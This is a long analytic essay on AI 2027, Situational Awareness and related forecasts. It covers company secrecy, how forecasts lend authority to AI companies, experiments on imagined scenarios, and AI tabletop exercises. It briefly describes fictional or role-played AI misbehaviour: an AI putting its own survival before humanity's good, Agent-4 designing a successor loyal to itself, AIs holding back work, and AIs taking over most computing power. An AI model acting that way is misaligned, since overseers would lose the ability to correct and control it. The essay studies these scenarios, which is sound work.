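Information about Anthropic's research has reached the public late and incomplete. In August the company published a risk report that put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a confidential version, in which Anthropic was less certain and called a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

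METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. A delay that long would take up about two-fifths of a nine-month takeoff before anyone outside the company had begun to decide what to do.

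The public also has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Competition might therefore push a company to release products sooner while hiding its methods more carefully.

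Yet OpenBrain is far more secretive than Anthropic. Outsiders examined Anthropic's data, published a conclusion the company had not drawn in public, and disclosed that it had removed evidence. Cotra notes that Anthropic also wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and she thinks it had already done so. The public knows roughly what is happening but can't check the details, whereas the public in *AI 2027* doesn't know that Agent-4 exists. Still, a company could become more secretive as its models improved, and METR had access only because Anthropic agreed to it.

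The idea that one company leads by months has less support. OpenAI and Anthropic both report large gains from AI in their own research, and outsiders can't easily tell who is ahead when the best models are unreleased. Leads could grow once AI does most of the research, as they do in *AI 2027*. In August 2027 of that scenario, China's DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and AI speeds up its algorithmic research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. At OpenBrain's pace, two months produces about four years of ordinary algorithmic research, and the gap grows by another 15 months' worth every month. Spying and staff who change employers would reduce the gap.

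The argument that insiders would make the decisions can hold even if no company has a clear lead. If three companies were level, three sets of executives and their government contacts would know what was happening, and competition would give each company another reason to keep going. The scenario would no longer have a single protagonist, but courts and voters would still learn only what the companies chose to reveal.

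### The objection from capital, chips and power

Investors, chipmakers and power companies could constrain an AI company that depends on them by refusing to supply more money, chips or electricity. *AI 2027* puts the cost of the computing equipment OpenBrain runs in 2026 at $200 billion. Its data centres need 6 gigawatts, almost a fifth of the power that AI uses in the United States, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Automated research adds to these costs. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs.

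The reply is that OpenBrain's backers and chipmakers would have to refuse their support before takeoff. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses only 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25 per cent for experiments. It chooses to keep improving its existing models rather than start new giant training runs. A large data centre usually takes more than nine months to build, so most of the capacity OpenBrain uses during takeoff comes from decisions its backers made earlier. Chipmakers who stopped deliveries in June could slow the later stages but couldn't take back the chips already in use.

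That reply works better for chips and investment than for electricity or rented data centres, which outsiders can cut off at any time. Computing power is also the main limit on research in *AI 2027*. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, yet the multiplier is only about 50 because there isn't enough computing power for their experiments. Losing half of its data centres would hurt OpenBrain immediately. But a landlord or power company would need to know what was running there and have a reason to break a valuable contract. It might also have to defy the White House, which by August has plans to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain.

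Investors have the most influence while OpenBrain is still raising money for its next data centres. If they had refused to fund it in 2025 or 2026, the superhuman coder would have arrived later, delaying every subsequent milestone. By October 2027, OpenBrain already has the computers it needs to reach superintelligence in December.

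## How company-centred futures lend authority to companies

An inaccurate scenario can still influence the future if readers respond by giving the companies in it more money, trust or power. Scholars of science and technology have studied such effects since at least the early 1990s, mostly in fields other than AI, and three of their concepts are useful for understanding AI scenarios.

### Imaginaries, expectations and vanguards

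In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim wrote about sociotechnical imaginaries, which are a society's shared visions of a desirable future built around a technology. Societies perform these visions in public and support them through their institutions. Nuclear power was one of Jasanoff and Kim's main examples. The American government promoted it under the slogan "Atoms for Peace", while South Korea's leaders tied it to national development. Both visions made the state look like the technology's natural steward.

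The sociology of expectations, which Harro van Lente, Mads Borup and others developed, studies how a promise about a technology attracts the money and people needed to fulfil it. Moore's law is an example. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, and chipmakers later planned their research around that pace because they expected their rivals to meet it. A forecast is performative when it helps bring about what it describes. This effect has limits, since planning couldn't have kept the doubling going if smaller transistors had been physically impossible.

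Stephen Hilgartner uses the term "vanguard vision" for a future promoted by the people closest to a technology. In synthetic biology, for example, a small group of researchers promised that engineers would build living things from standard parts, when most people had never heard of the field. Such a group claims the authority to say which futures are possible and which are desirable. Its vision becomes an imaginary only if institutions and the wider public adopt it.

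Neither *AI 2027* nor *Situational Awareness* is an imaginary by this definition, because a single text isn't a shared vision and hardly anyone wants the race ending of *AI 2027*. But Aschenbrenner, who counted himself among a few hundred people who understood what was coming, fits the description of a vanguard very well. Kokotajlo and colleagues fit it less well, because *AI 2027* invites readers to argue with its story and promised thousands of dollars in prizes.

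### Two chief executives imagine the future

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies these ideas to AI companies most fully. It compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI, which runs to about 1,000 words, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which is about ten times as long. Barkett read both closely for how they handle risk, uncertainty and the role of institutions, and found that they share four rhetorical moves despite their differences in length and tone.

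Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for writers who disclaim the role of prophet and then make prophecies anyway. Amodei explains that he has avoided writing about AI's benefits because he didn't want to sound like a propagandist or a prophet, then predicts cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Altman spends one sentence on the dangers before returning to the benefits. Careful writers also hedge, so Barkett proposes testing whether a hedge narrows the claims that follow it. Amodei's opening does not narrow his predictions.

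Teleological naturalisation means presenting AGI as the next stage of history, which hides the choices behind it. Altman places the Intelligence Age in a series that begins with the Stone Age, and sums up a long and contested research programme in the words "deep learning worked". Amodei writes that AI would take humanity more quickly to where it "was already headed".

Qualified acknowledgment means admitting a problem and then treating it as compatible with an optimistic forecast. Altman raises job losses, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the need for data and the slowness of the physical world, but still expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

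Finally, both essays imply that the companies are indispensable. Neither writer has to say so, because both describe a future that nobody can reach without the technology these companies build. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic write in similar ways, even though their companies compete and they have reasons to sound different. Barkett concludes that companies in their position are under pressure to write this way whoever leads them, but allows that imitation and shared commercial interests may explain part of the resemblance. If the conclusion is right, disclosure rules won't change much. Barkett would prefer public forums where companies have to appear as businesses with their own interests, and where people discuss each step in AI development as a choice.

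Barkett's descriptions of the essays are more convincing than the explanation. The study includes no essays from outside AI companies, so it can't show that only companies make these moves. Governments make at least one of them too. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable. Barkett's test for hedging is also hard to apply. Barkett calls Amodei's five limits a real attempt to work out where extra intelligence stops helping, which sounds like a hedge with some substance.

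Barkett also makes no claim about whether the essays persuade anyone. The method shows what a text is meant to do, but studying how readers respond would take different data. Barkett therefore calls the essays attempts to establish an imaginary.

### What changes when the story is a warning

*AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* are about the dangers of leaving AGI to companies, so it would be surprising if they made all four moves.

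The idea that AI companies are indispensable carries over best from the chief executives' accounts, though *AI 2027* is far more open about commerce than they are. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, has revenue, rivals, political allies and selfish reasons for secrecy. Yet the better ending also depends on OpenBrain, and outside alignment researchers help by going to work there. In Aschenbrenner's government project, the researchers are indispensable. A reader who accepts either story and wants to improve the outcome has to work through insiders. A warning can even raise a company's standing, because a company that might end the world sounds important enough for investors to value highly and presidents to consult.

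Closeness to the technology also makes a writer more credible, which Barkett treats as part of indispensability. Eli Lifland gave an example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The AI Futures Project's website at first showed a forecasting model with his estimates, labelled as his, but journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo. Lifland said this was because Kokotajlo is more prominent. Much of that prominence comes from Kokotajlo's public break with OpenAI, so some of the authority these futures confer goes to people who have left the companies.

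*Situational Awareness* treats the government takeover as bound to happen and dismisses a pause in a few words. *AI 2027* is more careful. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and Lifland told AXRP that the team worried a single ending would make them look too confident. Even so, superintelligence arrives in both endings. Lifland said the team tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Barkett complains that the chief executives never bring up alternatives. Kokotajlo's team, by contrast, considered one, rejected it as a prediction, and later published a much slower path as a recommendation.

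The other two moves are mostly absent. The benefits don't outweigh the risks in a story where AI may kill almost everyone, and Aschenbrenner uses the risks as a reason to build AGI quickly and securely. He also claims special insight openly, so his essay contains little self-exemption. *AI 2027* does contain some, since it calls itself one of many possible futures and then narrates events month by month. But its writers published probabilities and later graded their own predictions, so their disclaimer does better on Barkett's test than Amodei's does.

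A warning about AI can narrow the choices that readers consider. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos: *The Problem*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies the harms AI already causes. They argue that people who fear extinction tend to favour centralised control by experts, and that this sidelines wider democratic debate. *AI 2027* partly fits this description, because it shows readers one committee that either races or slows down. But Oldenburg and Papyshev studied only one text from each camp, and although they argue that such stories could shape policy, they don't trace any particular rule to one of them. Lawmakers also hear competing views. An analysis they cite of 302 responses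 to the draft of the EU's AI Act found several visions of what AI is and how far law should guide it.

### Does *Situational Awareness* create the race it describes?

An early critic of *Situational Awareness* argued in 2024 that the essay is performative, although Aschenbrenner presents it as a description. The critic relies on securitisation theory, an idea from international relations. It holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority calls it a threat to survival and the audience agrees, after which people accept measures they would normally reject. For example, a country might bomb a site just across its border if a missile fired from there killed five of its citizens, but nobody would expect it to bomb a power station there whose pollution killed ten of them every year.

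The critic is concerned with whose survival is at stake. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears examined ten cases of possible threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. According to the critic, Sears found that governments failed to deal with these threats when concern for their own nation's survival outweighed concern for everyone's. The critic counted 31 mentions of national security in *Situational Awareness* and six of humanity. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to the race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity.

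The prediction could then fulfil itself. American officials come to believe that the country's survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, so they fund a secret project. China's leaders see the project as a threat and speed up their own work. The two countries are now in a real race, and a treaty or a pause looks like surrender. The critic adds that a government would hardly pay for anything so expensive without this kind of alarm, so whether Aschenbrenner's forecast comes true depends partly on people believing it.

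One commenter on the critique replies that Aschenbrenner makes empirical claims, and that anyone who thinks they are wrong should explain why. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the critique, because an accurate forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A better reply is that the race came before the essay. Another commenter, discussing *AI 2027*, pointed out that American policymakers had spent more than a decade treating each new technology as a contest with China. The critic of *Situational Awareness* accepts something similar, citing Sears for the view that governments already saw AI as a route to national supremacy. Aschenbrenner may have strengthened this belief, but he didn't create it, and counting his words can't show by how much he strengthened it.

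### Does *AI 2027* make OpenAI's case to investors?

In August 2025 a blogger who reviewed *AI 2027* in detail called it OpenAI's investor pitch. OpenAI had taken in $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $9 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was raising $40 billion. The reviewer estimated that it would run out of money within about five years unless it raised more or changed course. On this view, selling chatbot subscriptions in a crowded market couldn't justify such sums, but investors might pay almost any price for a company whose AI would soon take over AI research.

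The scenario describes such a company. OpenBrain leads its competitors throughout, and by October 2027 a panel beside the story shows it with annual revenue of $191 billion and a value of $8 trillion. In one ending it also gets most of its American rivals' computing power. The reviewer found that wherever the evidence was inconclusive, such as on whether high benchmark scores mean an AI is useful, the scenario assumed the answer OpenAI would prefer.

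The reviewer suspects that Kokotajlo absorbed OpenAI's assumptions about how AGI would arrive during his two years there and kept them when he left, but doesn't accuse anyone of taking money to write this. On this view, Kokotajlo disagreed with the company about safety but still accepted the rest of its account of the future.

*AI 2027* states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aims to predict accurately. A footnote adds that some people present a recommendation as a prediction in the hope of making it come true, but that the writers "emphatically are not doing this". Their intentions don't refute the charge, which is about unconscious bias and how other people might use the text.

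The reply about the writers' careers is stronger. An AI researcher who knows Kokotajlo pointed out that most of the main writers had never worked at OpenAI or any similar company, and that Kokotajlo held broadly similar views before he joined. He was also willing to give up equity worth millions of dollars to stay free to criticise OpenAI. The reviewer answered that many stories about self-improving AI are possible, and that this one closely follows OpenAI's strategy. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, partly supports both sides, since it took rapid AI progress seriously before he joined OpenAI but had no dominant company.

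A story that suits a company can still be accurate, and OpenAI's revenue in 2025 kept pace with the scenario. The reviewer also doubted that coding assistants would speed up AI research much, but METR's 2026 findings at Anthropic have made that doubt hard to maintain. The assumption that would raise OpenAI's share price most, that one company would be months ahead, has held up less well.

The performative part of the charge holds only if investors relied on the story, but the review bases its argument on how well the scenario would serve OpenAI. The timing also weakens this part of the charge, because OpenAI announced its $40 billion funding round on 31 March 2025, three days before *AI 2027* appeared, although much of the money was due later.

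### Readers in government

An official can read a scenario, cite it, or act differently because of it. Evidence that officials have read a scenario is easy to find, but evidence that it changed what they did is rare, partly because they seldom explain where they got an idea.

JD Vance, the American Vice President, is the most senior known reader of *AI 2027*. Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo about the forecast for a *New York Times* podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Soon afterwards, Douthat interviewed Vance for the same podcast, in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Vance told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could end up at the mercy of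 Chinese AI.

People who follow AI policy disagreed about what Vice President Vance's reaction to the scenario meant. The reviewer who had called it an investor pitch thought the scenario had failed completely, since Vance had read a warning about unsafe AI and come away worried about China. One commenter was encouraged that Vance took the question of a pause seriously at all, given how much Washington wanted to win.

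Vance's answer fits either interpretation, and he might have given it without reading *AI 2027*. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Fortune (2025) described him as a vocal critic of European technology rules and wrote of an AI arms race between America and China. In June, Beall (2025) told a House committee that its members were probably "numb" to headlines about the AI race with China. To show that *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind, one would need to know what he thought about a pause before he read it.

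The best-known policy proposal that resembles *Situational Awareness* is also weak evidence that the essay influenced policy. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published the essay, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Aschenbrenner makes that comparison at length, but people have been calling for new Manhattan Projects for decades. The resemblance would be better evidence if the commission had adopted something more unusual, such as his suggestion to model an alliance on the Quebec Agreement.

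*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* have had a clearer influence on other policy writers. Harris and Harris investigated a project much like Aschenbrenner's, and both the Centre for Future Generations and RAND's reviewers received feedback from the *AI 2027* team. These researchers advise officials, who may therefore encounter the scenarios' ideas without being told their source. A critic of *Situational Awareness* noted that *The Economist* had published an article about "situational awareness" without naming Aschenbrenner.

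According to AXRP, *AI 2027* received about as much public attention as Lifland would have expected in the best tenth of cases. He had hoped that a story would feel more real to readers than an abstract argument, and he thinks it did. He also believes that many people are now entering AI safety because of it. If so, the scenario has changed outsiders' career decisions, though Lifland gave no numbers. The scenario was meant to start a debate about the future, but he was disappointed that so few good alternatives followed, which left the company-centred version with little competition from other scenarios.

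### Aschenbrenner's investors

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, which shares its name with his essay and invests in AI-related companies, is the clearest case of people acting on a forecast. Its investors gave their money to a man in his early twenties who was known mainly for predicting AGI by 2027. The fund managed $45 billion at its peak, though some of that came from investment gains, and some investors may have cared more about its returns than about the essay.

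The fund lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). These figures imply that it had multiplied investors' money about 5.4 times in the first half of the year (1.885 ÷ 0.35), so $100 invested at the start of January would have grown to about $539 by the end of June, then fallen to $189 by the end of September.

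Borrowing explains much of this. The fund had bet on AI partly with borrowed money, and when prices fell in July its lenders demanded more cash. It nearly collapsed, and sold much of its holdings in listed companies to the investment firm Citadel. Aschenbrenner told investors which risks he would now accept: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." A fund that borrows heavily can fail even if its forecast is right, so neither the gains nor the losses are much evidence of when AGI will arrive.

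A forecast can move money by changing what investors expect. When Aschenbrenner's fund buys existing shares, the cash goes to the sellers, not to the company. But demand from investors who expect AGI raises share prices, and a company with a high share price can raise money for data centres more cheaply. The sociology of expectations describes this mechanism, which gives Aschenbrenner a financial reason to want others to share his view. The fund's size limits its effect on company funding. Even $45 billion was only 15 per cent of what the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and they would have spent most of that whether or not he had written anything.

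Aschenbrenner's losses haven't made him more cautious about AI. His fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI shares and options before prices fell again in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reported that in November he was considering trading with borrowed money again.

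## What experiments and role-playing exercises show about scenarios

People who read *AI 2027* chose to read it, so nobody knows what they would have believed without it. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to imagine different futures. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI, such as elections and sport. Role-playing exercises are closer to AI scenarios because players act as presidents, chief executives and AIs, but they usually lack a comparison group.

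### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major end-of-season game, but the two groups predicted similar numbers of wins and losses. Asking some students in both experiments to explain how the event came about made no further difference.

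Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory ended up closer to the truth, but only because Carroll had happened to assign them the right candidate.

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that any task can raise people's confidence in a claim if it makes them temporarily treat the claim as true. They frame the question around the claim, look for evidence that bears on it, judge how well that evidence fits, and think less about other possibilities. Someone who spends an hour following OpenBrain month by month is temporarily treating the scenario as true in much the same way.

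A story seems to sway people even when they know it is invented. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it was more likely. In another experiment, on theories about social behaviour, the extra confidence lasted at least a week.

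Imagining can also change what people do. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think it more likely to happen to them. They also had residents of an Arizona city either hear about the benefits of cable television or imagine enjoying them. When the cable company later offered a subscription, about 47 per cent of those who had imagined the benefits signed up, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only heard about them.

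These results don't apply directly to AI scenarios. The participants spent minutes on a single event, while *AI 2027* gives readers a long chain of events with footnotes and data, some of which ought to change their minds. The results may apply more to the people who write scenarios. The *AI 2027* team imagined its future to the end, discarded the draft and imagined it again, which is far more practice than any reader gets.

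### When detail makes a forecast more convincing

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it includes a suspension. Yet Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1983 that the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first.

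The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Much of the detail in *AI 2027* works the same way. The claim that a private company will decide whether humanity survives sounds far-fetched on its own, but less so after reading about a stolen model, a worried safety team and a rival two months behind.

A simple calculation shows how far intuition can go wrong. Suppose that a company-centred story needs five things to be true:

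- AI automates coding.
- One company leads by months.
- The company keeps its best model to itself.
- Takeoff lasts less than a year.
- No outsider intervenes in time.

If five events are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.7 to the power of five, or about 17 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

But the five steps surely aren't independent. A fast takeoff leaves outsiders less time and might also widen the leader's advantage. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance and each later step has a 90 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a 46 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.9⁴). If the five always happened together or not at all, it would have a 70 per cent chance. Dependence can also lower the figure. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales, which makes a long lead harder to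 fund. If each later step has a 60 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of the whole story falls to 9 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps as if the steps were independent is a mistake that lets critics make almost any scenario look absurd. A low probability for one scenario also doesn't settle who will make the decisions, because company insiders might make them in other futures too, such as one with a slow takeoff or three equal companies. The overall probability that insiders decide includes all such futures.

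On a more charitable reading of the Istanbul result, the analysts who saw the shorter question may have missed a possible route, an invasion, that the longer question mentioned. In that case, the low estimate was the mistaken one. *AI 2027* offers a similar defence, saying that working out the whole picture made its writers notice connections they had overlooked and changed how likely they thought some events were. A useful reminder and a persuasive story would both raise the estimate, so the experiment can't show which one did.

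### Whether a second story undoes the first

Hirt and Markman tested a remedy by giving 307 psychology students the records of two firefighters, one successful and one not, and asking whether people who take risks make better firefighters. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records supported no conclusion. Some students then explained one possibility, either why risk-taking might help, why it might hurt or why it might not matter. Others explained two of these in turn, and a control group did maths problems instead. Finally, everyone rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 for none, and estimated the correlation.

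| What the students explained | Average rating | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-taking hurts | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why it doesn't matter | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Why it helps | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Any two of these | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

When students explained only why risk-taking helps, or only why it hurts, their beliefs shifted strongly in that direction. Explaining a second relationship removed the effect, regardless of the order, even when the second wasn't the opposite of the first. Students who explained two relationships also mentioned more possibilities when they justified their answers (1.58 on average, against 1.29 after one explanation), including some they hadn't been asked to explain.

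The remedy returned students to what they would have believed without the task, but that belief was still wrong. The control group saw a positive relationship in records that contained none, presumably because they already thought of firefighters as brave. A second AI scenario might likewise only return readers to their original opinions.

*AI 2027* has two endings, which may well stop some readers from feeling certain of doom. But in both, OpenBrain leads, a committee of insiders votes and superintelligence arrives. The students who explained two relationships considered different answers to the question they later judged, whereas *AI 2027* gives much the same answer twice, up to the vote, on who decides. Readers who want a second answer need a scenario with a different cast, such as one of the Centre for Future Generations' five. Hirt and Markman also found that an alternative has to seem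 plausible to have much effect, which is a problem for *AI 2040* because its writers think Plan A is unlikely.

This evidence gives some support to Sarma and colleagues' advice to prepare for a range of AI futures, though their own reason is different: planners tend to settle on futures that seem comfortable and probable. The firefighter experiment suggests that the futures in a set need to differ on the point in dispute, and that five versions of one race might leave planners about as confident that the race will happen as a single version would.

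### Stories about AI, and a missing experiment

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments on AI risk stories, with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described the harm it already does, or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

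This is evidence against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from everything else, but it's weaker evidence about long scenarios, because a headline takes seconds to read and has no plot. A reader can also worry about both bias and extinction while assuming that only a company's leaders can do anything about either.

None of these experiments varied who the protagonist was, so they can't show whether a company-centred story makes people think companies will decide what happens. An experiment that varied the protagonist wouldn't be hard to run.

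Four groups of readers would each get a different version of a short story about an AI that may be misaligned. The story follows either a safety researcher at the company or a lawyer at a regulator, and either the company's board or a judge decides whether to shut the AI down. The dates, the AI's abilities and the outcome stay the same. A fifth group would read an unrelated story, and a sixth would read two versions that differ in both viewpoint and decision-maker. Everyone would then estimate how likely a company, a government, a court or customers would be to settle such a question in reality, and list everyone who could change the outcome. They would answer the same questions again a week later.

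Readers would be persuaded by the storytelling if a change of viewpoint alone moved their estimates, but would be responding to a claim about the world if only a change of decision-maker did. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 2,350 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small difference between two groups (a fifth of a standard deviation, at the usual 5 per cent threshold). Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than four times as many people.

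### How the AI Futures Project runs its exercise

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise lasts four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. It begins in April 2027 of the project's own scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen the model and is running its own copy. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

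*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes the rules. Participants play the US government, the leading company's management, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. The scenario in this session started in January 2028, nine months later than in the standard version.

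In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, describes playing the AI. At his table of a dozen people, others played the President and the President's chief of staff, and one player represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler rolled dice to determine his AI's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival before humanity's good. He admitted that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could.

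The main page of *AI 2027* lists about 25 exercises among the influences on the scenario, while the project's *About Us* page mentions "more than a dozen", with hundreds of different people. Twenty-five exercises with 8 to 14 players each would have 200 to 350 seats, so the higher count fits hundreds of participants better. The project has now run more than 30 exercises.

The reported results are descriptive and don't include counts. Most sessions end with superintelligence, and all include cyberattacks. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few sessions escalate to a world war. The AI is aligned in some sessions and misaligned in others. Sometimes the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the company takes power. So even players who start from the scenario's premises don't always reach the division of power it describes.

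Most sessions reach superintelligence, but this is weak evidence about whether takeoff will be fast. In the session that Adler joined, AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* regardless of what the players believed about it. Exercises also helped shape the scenario that later exercises use as their starting point. Players can still test how people in those roles might behave if the premises were true.

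The starting date matters nearly as much as the pace. The AI Futures Project chose April 2027 because it was the last point in its story that felt close to a robust prediction, and because it thought major government intervention was unlikely before a company had automated research engineering. By then investors have paid for the data centres and Congress has passed no law about internal deployment, and the players can't revisit those decisions.

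### Who has a seat

The Montréal session had a role for the press and public, but none for a judge, legislator, investor or business customer. Whoever plays "Reality" has to represent them, along with allied governments and everything else.

An actor that nobody plays is unlikely to surprise anyone. A player representing OpenBrain's largest customer would spend four hours looking for ways to use a contract, and might threaten to cancel it after a leak. A facilitator could think of the same threat, but is busy making rulings for a dozen people. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* includes a complaint about this limit from someone who had played in an AI Futures exercise and a shorter game. The player wanted to trust that the simulated world would respond accurately to creative strategies, but felt that the game master had too little time to improvise those responses.

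The time limit also makes it hard for courts to play a role. A four-hour session allows at most eight turns, or two years of simulated time. A trial like the Google search case, which took almost four years, would outlast the game even if someone sued in the first turn. A judge could still grant an injunction, but a player would have to think to request one, and the facilitator would have to decide whether the judge agreed.

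Adler writes that each participant played a character with influence over AI development and its effects. This is a sensible way to assign a dozen roles, but it means the organisers decided who matters before the game started, so the game can't be evidence that nobody else matters.

Including outsiders wouldn't necessarily give them power. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement role-played the arrival of AGI at an exercise in Warsaw. Moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts, and mass campaigns struggled against political crackdowns and governments' fear of unrest. This fits the view that ordinary politics loses influence in a crisis, though here too the organisers had a large part in shaping the crisis.

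Two AI Futures sessions came close to the missing experiment by changing which government was competent. In one, the American executive branch took the danger of AI very seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was careful and capable while everyone else behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. According to someone who played in both, China had too little to offer the United States, which was ahead in computing power, and only about nine months to act before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, and he wanted to try again. Two sessions with different players can't settle much, but a scenario's ending may depend on which actor is assumed to be capable.

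Users took part in the second session indirectly. The general public had access to the most advanced AIs for part of the game, but this didn't change the outcome. The five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so everyone else's AIs could only cause local trouble and issue warnings.

### What players find that a writer might miss

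The best argument for role-playing exercises is that no single person controls every character, as the writer of a scenario does. In a story, the President believes OpenBrain's assurances because the writer needs him to. In an exercise, the person playing the President may not believe them, and whoever plays the company then has to find a better answer.

Some results of these exercises would be hard for one person to invent. In one AI Futures exercise, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build superintelligence because they doubted they could control it. Their refusal would stop takeoff at the point where it speeds up in *AI 2027*, when Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. In another exercise, the Western AGI was aligned, but only its player knew. Whenever the Western players tried to get more out of it, it said it was holding back, and they were horrified because they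 took this as proof of misalignment. The player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to make the transition smooth. In the session with the capable China, a power struggle broke out inside an American company, and it suddenly mattered who was at the computers writing the AI's standing instructions.

These episodes show what could happen but not how often it would. They also depend on what players know. AI researchers can probably play a company's safety team realistically, and congressional staff know how slowly bills move. But no player can draw on experience to play a superintelligence, and few are likely to have ordered a cyberattack.

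### A second programme with similar seats

The other long-running programme is *Intelligence Rising*, a game that academics have been developing since 2019. Its designers wanted decision-makers to test their assumptions and get a better sense of what advanced AI might do as it develops, according to a page about the game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In a session of about four hours, 4 to 12 players act as government leaders and company executives, using cards and dice.

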